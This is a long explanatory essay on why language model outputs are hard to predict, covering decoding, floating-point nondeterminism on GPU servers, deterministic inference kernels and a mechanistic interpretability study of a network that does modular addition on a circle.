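# Whether a language model's output is unpredictable because of its size or because of a fundamental limit

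## What it means to predict a language model's output

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation and carry out tasks. Anyone who has a model's files can list every number in it and every operation it performs, but nobody can say with certainty what it will write without running it. Some people attribute this to the model's size, because it does too much arithmetic for anyone to follow. Others think some of its behaviour would be unpredictable no matter how much computing power the predictor had. Much of the disagreement depends on what "predict" and "fundamental" mean, and neither word is clear until one knows how the program works.

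### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A production model has a fixed vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens and represents any text as a sequence of token numbers. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the sequence so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. This computation uses only arithmetic. The network looks up a list of numbers for each token in the sequence and sends those lists through many layers that multiply, add and rescale them. The numbers that training adjusts, most of them multipliers, are the model's parameters, or weights, and they don't change after training.

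A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i and τ is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 1 they get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At τ = 0.5 the leading token rises to 87% and the last falls below 2%. As τ approaches 0 the leading token takes everything, and the program simply picks the highest logit each time. This is greedy decoding, and it involves no random draw. At any higher temperature the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

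The model then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence, until it selects an end marker or reaches a length limit. A thousand-token answer therefore takes about a thousand forward passes, each of which depends on every token before it. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they generate this text the same way.

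*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole procedure, including training, in under 50 lines of pseudocode. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a complete working model in 200 lines of Python. It has 4,192 parameters and a vocabulary of 27 tokens, the letters of the alphabet and one marker. It trains on some 32,000 first names in about a minute on a laptop, and then produces new ones such as "kamon" and "vialan". Karpathy also lists how a model like ChatGPT differs, including the hardware, the tokens and the hundreds of billions of parameters, and says that none of these differences alters the core algorithm.

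### What "fully specified" covers

Fixing a language model's output requires fixing five things: the weights, the code, the input, the random seed and the arithmetic. The code includes the temperature and any other rule for choosing tokens. The input is everything in front of the model, which is usually more than the user typed, because operators put their own instructions, the system prompt, ahead of the user's message. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) traces the distinctive manner of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to one such hidden line. The random seed is the number from which a computer generates its supposedly random draws, and the same seed gives the same draws. The arithmetic matters because computers round, and on a shared server the load from other users can change the result, according to a finding that Willison (2025) relays on his blog.

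With all five fixed, the output is a mathematical function of the input. A customer of a commercial service knows only the message they typed, which is part of one of the five.

### Five things people mean by predicting

Suppose a model using greedy decoding is given the prompt "Is 221 a prime number? Explain in one paragraph." (221 is 13 times 17, so it is not prime.) Whether the reply is predictable depends on the kind of prediction we mean.

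The least demanding kind of prediction is replication, which means running an exact copy of the model on the same input. This reproduces the paragraph word for word if the five items match, and it requires no insight into the model. It takes as much computation as the original run. Replication shows that the reply to this one prompt can be calculated, although it may not seem like real prediction, since the predictor learns the reply only by producing it.

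Shortcut prediction means predicting the same paragraph with substantially less computation. Engineers use a related technique, speculative decoding, to make models faster. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes how a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in parallel. Under greedy decoding, a guess passes if it matches the token the large model would have picked. The large model still processes every token, so the technique saves time but not computation, but the acceptance rate shows how well a small model predicts a larger one. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, measured this rate on 200 prompts for a draft model of 1.1 billion parameters and a target of 7 billion. The large model consistently accepted more than one guessed token per step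 on average only on chat prompts, even though the draft model could offer several alternative continuations at once. Surprisingly, the probabilities were also most spread out on chat prompts. Both models are now old and small, and a better-matched pair might do better. For the 221 prompt, a small model would probably predict stock phrases like "is not a prime number" but might well miss which factor the reply mentions first, so the paragraph is partly predictable, with no guarantee about any particular word.

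Property prediction means predicting a feature of the outputs for many inputs, such as whether the model ever calls a composite number prime, without predicting their exact wording. For numbers below 10,000 and one fixed prompt wording, fewer than 10,000 runs are enough to find out. Testing every wording a user might choose is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. Certainty then requires an argument from the weights or the code. That argument is sometimes easy. If the software removes a certain token from the candidates at every step, we know that token will never appear, even if we can't predict a single sentence of the output. Reproducing each reply and proving something about all replies are therefore different abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee having the other.

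Another way to predict a model's output is to understand its mechanism. Someone with that understanding could tell from the weights whether the model tests 221 for small divisors, recalls a stored fact about it, or relies on a surface cue such as the final digit, and could then also predict particular successes and failures on 223 or 323. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations the parts of a network carry out, seek this kind of knowledge. Reading the code is not enough to get it, because microgpt's code specifies only how the program uses its 4,192 weights, and the weights are unlabeled. Salvaggio quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and in this sense the reply to the 221 prompt is mostly unpredictable at present.

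Finally, someone may want to forecast a model that nobody has trained yet, so there are no weights to copy or study. According to Karpathy, developers run many smaller experiments to find the right settings before a full training run, where a mistake can waste millions of dollars. These experiments typically track the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In microgpt, the loss falls over 1,000 training steps from about 3.3, the value for blind guessing among 27 tokens, to about 2.37. Someone could forecast the loss of next year's model quite well and still not know what it will write about 221. The dispute about emergent abilities is partly about whether they could at least foresee that it will be able to recognise primes.

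### Four things people mean by a fundamental limit

In its strongest sense, "fundamental" means that no algorithm exists for the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the usual definition of an undecidable problem, one that no algorithm can solve for all inputs, regardless of computing resources. The definition applies to whole classes of questions, so a question about what all programs of a general kind will eventually do can be undecidable. The reply to the 221 prompt, up to some length limit, cannot be, because it is a single finite calculation. Undecidability is still relevant to language models because *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) presents a proof that repeatedly feeding an existing model's outputs back to it suffices for universal computation, the ability to carry out any computation. The paper itself uses this result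 to argue against a limit, on the grounds that if trained models are universal computers, their observed failures cannot come from an inherent lack of computational power.

A more modest claim, called computational irreducibility, is that an algorithm for predicting the output exists but none takes less computation than running the model. If this holds for some behaviour, we can still predict that behaviour by replicating the model's computation, but not by a shortcut.

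In other cases, prediction is limited because nobody can know the starting state exactly. Weather forecasters, for example, measure the atmosphere imperfectly, and small errors grow. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) distinguishes this limit from undecidability and suggests that language models may show it when their output drifts over long chains of reasoning, though the paper calls the example "illustrative rather than empirical". Unlike the atmosphere's, a language model's starting state is a finite string of digits, which anyone with access can copy without error. The limit can therefore apply only to a predictor who lacks part of the specification, such as an outsider without the weights or an operator who kept no record of the server load.

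Some limits hold only for a particular predictor. The essay *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* defends the phrase "black box" in this relative sense. It argues that, by default, people have about as much insight into a trained model as into an encrypted computation for which they lack the key. The obstacle disappears for anyone who has the key. Such a limit may be permanent for a person with pencil and paper but trivial for a data centre, so a claim that a model is unpredictable in this sense is incomplete unless it names the predictor.

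### The two positions

On the size view, people fully understand each arithmetic step in a language model, and the output is hard to predict because there are so many steps. Salvaggio writes that "black box" refers to "the immense scale and complexity of weight assignments in the model" and to nothing more mysterious. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) is far more alarmed in tone but gives the same cause, "the sheer inhuman number of variables" behind each next word. A piece in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing professionals, calls deep learning a "number-crunching white box" whose results do not fit familiar human concepts. If this view is right, people should already be able to predict and explain what a small enough model does, and better tools and more computing power should let them do the same for larger ones.

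On the other view, someone could know every step of a model's computation and still be unable to predict its output, for reasons other than scale. The best-known advocate of this view is the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he grants that one can trace every computational step of a trained network. He denies that one can expect a "global human-level explanation" of what it is doing, because in his account training works by picking up bits of irreducible computation that happen to serve the goal. He allows for "pockets" of reducibility where regular laws hold, such as the smooth curves of aggregate training behaviour. Others who believe in a limit base their case on undecidability or on sensitivity to small differences. Like Wolfram, they expect that some of the unpredictability would remain in a model small enough to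 print on a page, or for a predictor with unlimited resources.

### Why certainty about a whole answer is a harsh standard

People who complain that nobody can say *with certainty* what a model will write are holding prediction to a very high standard. Suppose a predictor gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all T tokens of an answer right is then p^T, which is about 0.37 for p = 0.999 and T = 1,000. Even a very accurate predictor that errs on only one token in a thousand would therefore get at least one token wrong in nearly two out of three answers of that length.

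| Chance of getting each token right | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When p is close to 1, p^T is roughly e^(−T(1−p)), where T(1−p) is the expected number of wrong tokens. If that number is one, the chance of a flawless prediction is about 1/e, or 37%, whatever the length, which is why that figure recurs. To have a 99% chance of predicting a thousand tokens flawlessly, the predictor could make only about one error per hundred thousand tokens.

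This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is false. The same formula appears in the debate about whether models must go wrong in long outputs. If each token has an independent chance e of being an error, the chance of a correct answer of n tokens is (1−e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) call that argument brittle in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. In the studies they cite, only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and the rest become more predictable as the text goes on. If the same share applied to an outsider's guesses, a thousand-token answer would contain 50 to 100 uncertain tokens, and a predictor with p = 0.99 on those and certainty on the rest would get the whole answer right between 37% and 61% of the time. This estimate is generous because Arbuzov and colleagues are concerned with correctness, and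 a correct answer can use any of several synonyms, while an exact prediction must name the one the model uses.

Successes also cluster. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) logged about 39 million rounds of guessing and checking on Qwen3-8B, a model of 8 billion parameters. Later positions in a run of guesses count only if all the earlier guesses passed, and the tokens at those positions were mostly easy, so the study had to correct for this to compare positions fairly. Such clustering can make p^T far too low. Suppose a predictor gets 90% of thousand-token answers entirely right and misses one token in ten in the rest. It is right on 99% of tokens overall, and from that figure the formula would put its chance of getting a whole answer right at 0.004% instead of 90%. So p^T shows that a good per-token score can hide a low chance of getting a whole answer right, but estimating that chance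 for a given predictor requires testing it on whole answers.

An exact match may be more than anyone needs. In the calculation, a single wrong synonym makes the whole prediction wrong, even if every later word matches. Someone who only wants to know whether the model will call 221 prime may need to predict just one token near the start of the reply, in which case T is 1.

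## Whether the same input always gives the same output

People who ask ChatGPT the same question twice usually get two different answers. This seems to count against the claim that a language model is predictable in principle, because the argument for that claim assumes that the model is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. If that assumption is false, even an exact copy of the model may write something different.

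A model can give two different answers to the same question because it picks each token by a random draw, because of rounding in the arithmetic, or because it received inputs that the user did not see. The same input still always gives the same output, but only if "input" includes everything that causes these differences as well as the prompt.

### The random draw

The random draw is the easiest source of variation to remove, with greedy decoding or a fixed seed. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for an open-source library that runs language models, gives an example request with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42. The request returns the same text every time if the operator has turned on the library's deterministic mode. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes the same feature in another library, where 42 is the default seed. Someone who doesn't know the seed can at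 best give probabilities for what comes next.

Companies that sell access to their models promise less. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort" to return the same output for repeated requests with the same seed and settings, and says the outputs should be mostly identical. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even then, and that longer replies vary more. The seed option may also be going away. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that one of the company's interfaces lists the seed as deprecated and another lacks it.

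A forward pass is pure arithmetic and involves no chance, so the leftover variation has to come from the way computers carry out that arithmetic. OpenAI instead attributes it to "the inherent non-determinism of our models", which would make the premise false if it were literally true.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows how this can lose precision, using a toy format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer stores it as 1,250 and drops the remaining 3.4.

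Real formats keep more digits, but the number is still limited. In the sum (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, the exact value of the bracket has 22 digits. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16, so the computer rounds the bracket to 1e20 and loses the 0.1. Subtracting 1e20 then leaves 0. If the computer works out 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) instead, the two large numbers cancel first and the answer is 0.1. Ordinary addition is associative, which means that moving the brackets in a sum doesn't change the result, but floating-point addition is not.

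The discrepancy is usually tiny. Thinking Machines Lab added the numbers 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is 0, but the additions gave 102 different totals, none further from 0 than about 8 × 10^−17.

Language models, however, usually run on 16-bit numbers, which are far less precise. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 65,504, the largest number that one common 16-bit format can hold. In that format, (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 equals 1, but 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) equals 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

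Computing a logit takes many sums, often with thousands of terms each, so adding the terms in a different order can change the logit's last digits. This usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens are nearly tied for the highest logit, the change can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from a different token.

### Why server load changes the order

So far nothing is random, because a program could add the terms in the same order every time. Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many cores that work at once. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order varies because the core that finishes first gets its result added first. On a GPU, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time, and the forward pass of a typical language model contains no operation whose order depends on which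 core finishes first.

According to the post, the cause is instead the load on the server. A server saves time by processing requests from many users together in a batch. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work among the cores according to the size of the batch. A large batch gives every core enough to do, so each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits up each sum. It might cut 1,000 terms into four groups of 250, give each group to a different core, and then add the four subtotals. The terms are the same, but the rounding happens in different places. A user's logits therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

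How the server splits up a single request can also affect the output. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares a server that reads 100 tokens and then generates 50 more with a server that reads all 150 at once. The text is identical, but the two servers group the numbers differently when they add them.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server as a whole is still deterministic, since the same set of requests gives the same set of replies. The variation looks random to users only because they can't see the other requests. On this account, the variation in a server of this kind doesn't come from inherent non-determinism.

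A batch-invariant kernel solves this problem by adding up the terms for a given request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. This is hardest for attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, because the number of terms grows with the text. The post's solution is to split the earlier tokens into stretches of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of stretches. A thousand earlier tokens then always make three stretches of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

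Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 greedy completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. Each completion was 1,000 tokens long. With ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They first differed in how they gave his birthplace, with 992 continuing with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

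Xin and colleagues found the same pattern with two models and a much larger set of questions. They varied the load by giving each model the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test 8 at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. With greedy decoding and standard settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion parameters) changed its text depending on the load on 790 problems (60%) and its final answer on 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 484 and 16. In the serving library's deterministic mode, the text never changed. Rounding is therefore much less of a problem for predicting a model's final answer than for predicting its full text.

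### What repeatability costs

Operators accept this variation because the kernels that cause it are fast. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 replies of around 100 tokens each from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The standard setup took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic version.

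Other measurements show much larger slowdowns. *CoRun* (2026) finds batch-invariant matrix multiplication up to 36 times slower than the standard kind, though that figure is for a single operation, not a whole model. Xin and colleagues tested complete systems on four GPUs under realistic traffic. Per token of output, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The biggest gaps arose where the slower system could not keep up and its queue kept growing, so they overstate the slowdown an operator with enough hardware would see.

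Both papers also offer ways to reduce the slowdown. *CoRun* pads every batch with filler to a fixed shape, so that most of the ordinary fast kernels add in the same order each time. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the software switches between kernels, or changes their settings, as the batch grows. Their system identifies the few values that drive those choices and freezes them before the server starts. This cut the slowdown to between 4% and 17%. However, the frozen values have to suit the traffic. On one workload, values tuned for a different kind of traffic made replies take more than four times as long.

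The main open-source libraries now offer deterministic operation, but not by default. SGLang requires the operator to set a flag. As of late 2026, vLLM still describes its batch-invariant mode as a beta feature, though it has tested the mode on dozens of models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The mode runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, whereas an earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* listed only two series of NVIDIA chips. vLLM also has a version for some Huawei processors. The guarantee still has gaps. For example, it does not cover some unusual layer sizes when the operator spreads a model over several GPUs.

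### Using more digits instead

An alternative to fixing the order of addition is to use more precise numbers, so that the order matters less. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (September 2026) tested how much this helps. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on film reviews and text messages, using greedy decoding and batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, and compared the first, fifth, tenth and twentieth generated tokens across batch sizes. Khatri did this with 32-bit numbers and with two 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, which divide their bits differently between digits and exponent.

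| Number format | Bits for the digits | First token differs | Token differs by position 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | 0% | 0% |
| float16 | 10 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 2.1% | 25% |

The size of the rounding errors is consistent with this explanation. Changing the batch size disturbed the numbers inside the network about 8 times as much in bfloat16 as in float16, and float16 has three more binary digits of precision, which make it 2^3 = 8 times finer. The float16 figures exclude Gemma because its internal values exceeded float16's smaller range and turned into error codes.

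In 32-bit arithmetic, none of the 5,610 comparisons per model showed a different token. Rounding still made the internal numbers after the prompt differ between batch sizes by just under one part in a million, but these differences happened to be too small to change a token. Khatri cautions that the result is specific to one set of GPUs and kernels. Production servers also use batches larger than 16, and a chain of thought runs to thousands of tokens rather than the 20 tested.

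Full 32-bit arithmetic also slows generation, by 4.2 to 13.1 times per token according to *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026). They found that most kernels already add in 32 bits internally, and that the error arises mainly when a kernel passes on its result in 16 bits. Keeping more precision at those points matched the 32-bit system's consistency on their tasks and added 70% to 120% to the time per token. They also argue that most users don't need bit-for-bit identity, only errors too small to change the answer. That seems right for a hospital that wants the same diagnosis code twice, but it doesn't guarantee identical text, because an error that is usually too small to matter will sometimes change the next token when the top two candidates are nearly tied.

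### Running the same model on different chips

Batch-invariant kernels make a model's output repeatable on one installation, but differences return when the model is moved to another type of GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on four sets of maths and science problems, using three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software. With greedy decoding in bfloat16, the text differed between at least two of the GPU types for between 31% and 100% of the problems in each set. Computing in 32 bits reduced this to at most 0.51%.

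Different chips can give different outputs for the same input because they run different kernels and because they round differently. NVIDIA's GPUs contain special circuits for matrix multiplication, and the company doesn't document exactly how they round. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) traces differences between GPU generations down to a single instruction. Badash and colleagues give an example in which the dot product of two four-number lists is exactly 0.002. An A100 GPU returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0.

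The same paper contains the best evidence that the premise still holds. Undocumented rounding follows rules, and outsiders have now worked out many of them. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to the circuits to find out in what order they add, how many digits they keep and when they round. From the results they built a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduced the GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit in every test they ran, including matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. They only need to know which GPU did the original work.

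Cooper and colleagues instead tried to make different GPUs produce identical text. They avoided the special circuits, used only operations whose rounding an industry standard defines exactly, and fixed the order of addition in the network's main matrix multiplications. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, the text was then identical across GPUs. In the other combination, the text differed on one problem, at one token out of 381,426, but the final answer was the same. They traced the difference to an attention kernel that they had not fixed. They describe getting identical output on chips from different makers as an open problem.

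Most deterministic systems don't try to produce identical output across different types of GPU. *BlockLock* (2026) defines reproducibility separately for each deployment and treats each type of GPU as a separate deployment. Xin and colleagues limit their guarantee in the same way. Repeating the arithmetic exactly therefore requires the same type of chip, the same software version and, with ordinary kernels, the same batch. A server's operator could in principle record all of these.

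### The case for leaving the variation in

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that trying to remove variation is a mistake, because a language model represents a probability distribution over possible replies and giving one fixed reply per prompt hides most of it. For instance, a dangerous reply that turns up once in a few hundred draws may never appear in a test that runs each prompt once with greedy decoding. Some reasoning methods also depend on variation. In self-consistency, the program samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer. Joshi and colleagues would prefer developers to aim for stable frequencies of the different outcomes, or for replies that keep the same meaning, rather than for bit-for-bit identical output.

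Joshi and colleagues argue persuasively that a single greedy reply is a poor guide to what a model will do across thousands of conversations at a higher temperature. But this is an objection to greedy decoding and single runs more than to batch-invariant kernels. An operator can run those kernels with a different seed for each request, as SGLang's documentation recommends for training, and get replies that are both varied and repeatable. They also distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and the benefits they find in variety come almost entirely from the sampling.

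Rounding noise is also a bad substitute for sampling. In the Feynman experiment, the two continuations must have been almost equally likely for rounding to decide between them, so sampling at temperature 1 would have picked them about equally often. The actual split was 992 to 8, which depends on the batch sizes that happened to occur on the server and is almost no guide to the model's uncertainty.

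The noise can also harm training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates replies and another recomputes their probabilities to adjust the weights. Xin and colleagues trained a small model with a recipe known to be unstable in bfloat16. The average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary kernels, but reached 0.843 when both programs used identical arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse in its training run, although a standard statistical correction also prevented it there.

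### Inputs the user does not see

Even with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, two requests that look the same to the user can reach the model as different prompts. Cooper and colleagues found an example by accident. The template that prepares prompts for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date, so the prompt changed when tests ran past midnight. As a result, GPUs that would otherwise have agreed on every problem appeared to disagree on up to 37.6% of them. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure differences caused by the hardware.

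The model can change too. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the name "chat-latest" refers to whichever version currently serves paying ChatGPT users, and the company replaced that version on November 24, 2026. A customer who sent the same request under the same name before and after that date was using two different models. OpenAI returns a code for some of its models, called the system fingerprint, that changes when the company alters its server configuration. Customers can use the code to detect such a change but not to undo it. OpenAI says these changes may happen a few times a year.

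Dates, hidden instructions and version numbers are fixed before the model starts to write, but agents also receive input after they start. Agents are language models that a program allows to take actions such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. In September 2026 OpenAI added a feature that lets developers have agents complete tasks in a web browser the company hosts. When such an agent opens a page, the page's contents become part of its input, and the next tokens depend on them. If someone asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, the weights, the prompt and the seed don't determine which flight it will book, because that also depends on the prices stored on the airlines' computers.

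The model alone therefore doesn't determine the run. An operator who saves every page and tool result can reproduce the run afterwards by feeding them back in the same order, provided the arithmetic also matches. If a rounding difference leads the agent to click on a different link, the recording is useless from then on because it doesn't contain the page the agent now requests. Predicting the run in advance is harder, because it also requires predicting the websites and the people who change them, some of whom may be reacting to what the agent did a minute earlier.

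The same is true of other programs that use outside data. Nobody can work out tomorrow's total in a spreadsheet that downloads share prices, although every formula in it is simple. The premise applies again if the operator closes off the environment, for example by running the agent on a machine with saved copies of websites, a simulated clock and no outside connection. The model and its surroundings then form one larger deterministic program, and anyone with a full copy can rerun it.

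## The argument that the obstacle is size, and the evidence from small models

Because a forward pass is only arithmetic, a person with enough time could rerun a language model with pencil and paper. People who hold the size view conclude that the only obstacle to predicting a language model is the amount of arithmetic. Their argument goes like this:

1. Anyone with the model's files can read every weight.
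2. Every step of the calculation is simple arithmetic.
3. Researchers have understood small networks.
4. Large networks differ from small ones only in how much arithmetic they contain.
5. So large networks are opaque only because they are large.

Whether this argument works depends on what "opaque" means. If it means that nobody can work out the output by hand, then readable weights and simple arithmetic are enough to show that the obstacle is size. If it means that nobody can explain the output, the argument also depends on researchers having explained the output of small networks, and on that success carrying over to large ones.

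### How long the arithmetic takes by hand

During a forward pass, the network multiplies most of its weights by some number once per token and adds each result to a running total, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. A person doing one operation every second without stopping would need about two seconds per parameter to process one token.

| Parameters | Example | Time by hand for one token |
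|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | a toy network | 50 minutes |
| 4,192 | microgpt | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 7 billion | a small open model | 440 years |
| 70 billion | a mid-sized open model | 4,400 years |

Calculating a thousand-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model by hand would take about 4.4 million years. These figures are rough because they leave out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, and they are too high for models that use only some of their weights for each token. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second could in theory compute one of those tokens in about 0.14 milliseconds, so the amount of calculation is an obstacle for people working by hand but hardly one for data centres.

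Someone who spends 50 minutes on the toy network will know its next output, but may not know why the network produced it or what it would produce from a slightly different input. Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), warned against assuming that when a mind learns a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation beforehand. Similarly, the weights determine what a network will do, but someone who has read every weight still has to work it out.

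### A network that adds on a circle

The best evidence that researchers can understand a small network comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to do modular addition. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, but here there were 113 positions instead of 12. The network read two numbers and an equals sign, and produced a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers.

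The network had four attention heads, which combine information from the two numbers, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) with 512 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it is negative, a rule called ReLU. The dimensions in the paper imply roughly 226,000 parameters. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network memorised those first and started to get nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

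Nobody programmed a method of addition into the network. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that it had come to treat numbers as angles. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. Here P is the number of positions (113) and k, the frequency, is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle as they run from 0 to P. The network stores the point as its two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates of the two inputs according to the school formulas for adding angles:

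cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The final matrices compare the resulting angle with that of every candidate answer c. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the results, so the logit is approximately

logit(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))

where α_k is the strength of frequency k. A cosine is largest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and a+b−c gives such an angle when c is the correct answer.

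Take a smaller circle with 7 positions and one frequency, k = 1, and add 5 and 4. Each position is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, from the next. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The formulas combine these into the point (−0.22, 0.97), which is at 102.9 degrees. That is the position of 2, and 5 + 4 = 9 does leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The logits confirm it:

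| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(9−c)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 positions, a single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from the closest wrong ones. At k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and the answers on either side of it would score 0.998. The trained network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and each gives nearly the top score to different wrong answers. If all five had equal strength, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

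Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. They replaced its logits, about 1.4 million numbers over all inputs, with the formula above and five fitted strengths. The formula captured 95% of the variance in the logits, and using it lowered the network's loss on unseen sums. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The part of the network that the formula leaves out therefore seems to have made its predictions slightly worse.

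Someone can therefore predict this network's answer with one addition and perhaps a subtraction, while running the network takes around 450,000 operations. But anyone who knew the training task and the test score could have made the same prediction without looking at the weights. Understanding the mechanism helps with prediction when it provides information that the task description doesn't, such as where the network will fail.

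The circle made the network understandable, and the simplicity of the individual steps contributed little. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes networks that learned modular addition with weights limited to two or three values, which makes the arithmetic about as simple as it can be. These networks tended to learn similar circle-based methods, but the researchers found them no easier to interpret, and if anything harder, because the coarse weights added noise.

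### Other networks solve the same problem differently

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that understanding one network doesn't mean understanding every network trained on the same task. The researchers trained transformers to add two numbers on a circle of 59 positions. A standard transformer used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which the paper calls the Clock. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it always gave both numbers equal weight, the resulting network reached perfect accuracy by a method that nobody had described before.

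This method, which they call the Pizza, starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its direction shows half of the sum. The network doubles that angle to get the full sum. The drawback is that two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the centre, where the direction is hard to read. The logits for one frequency show this as an extra factor:

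logit(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

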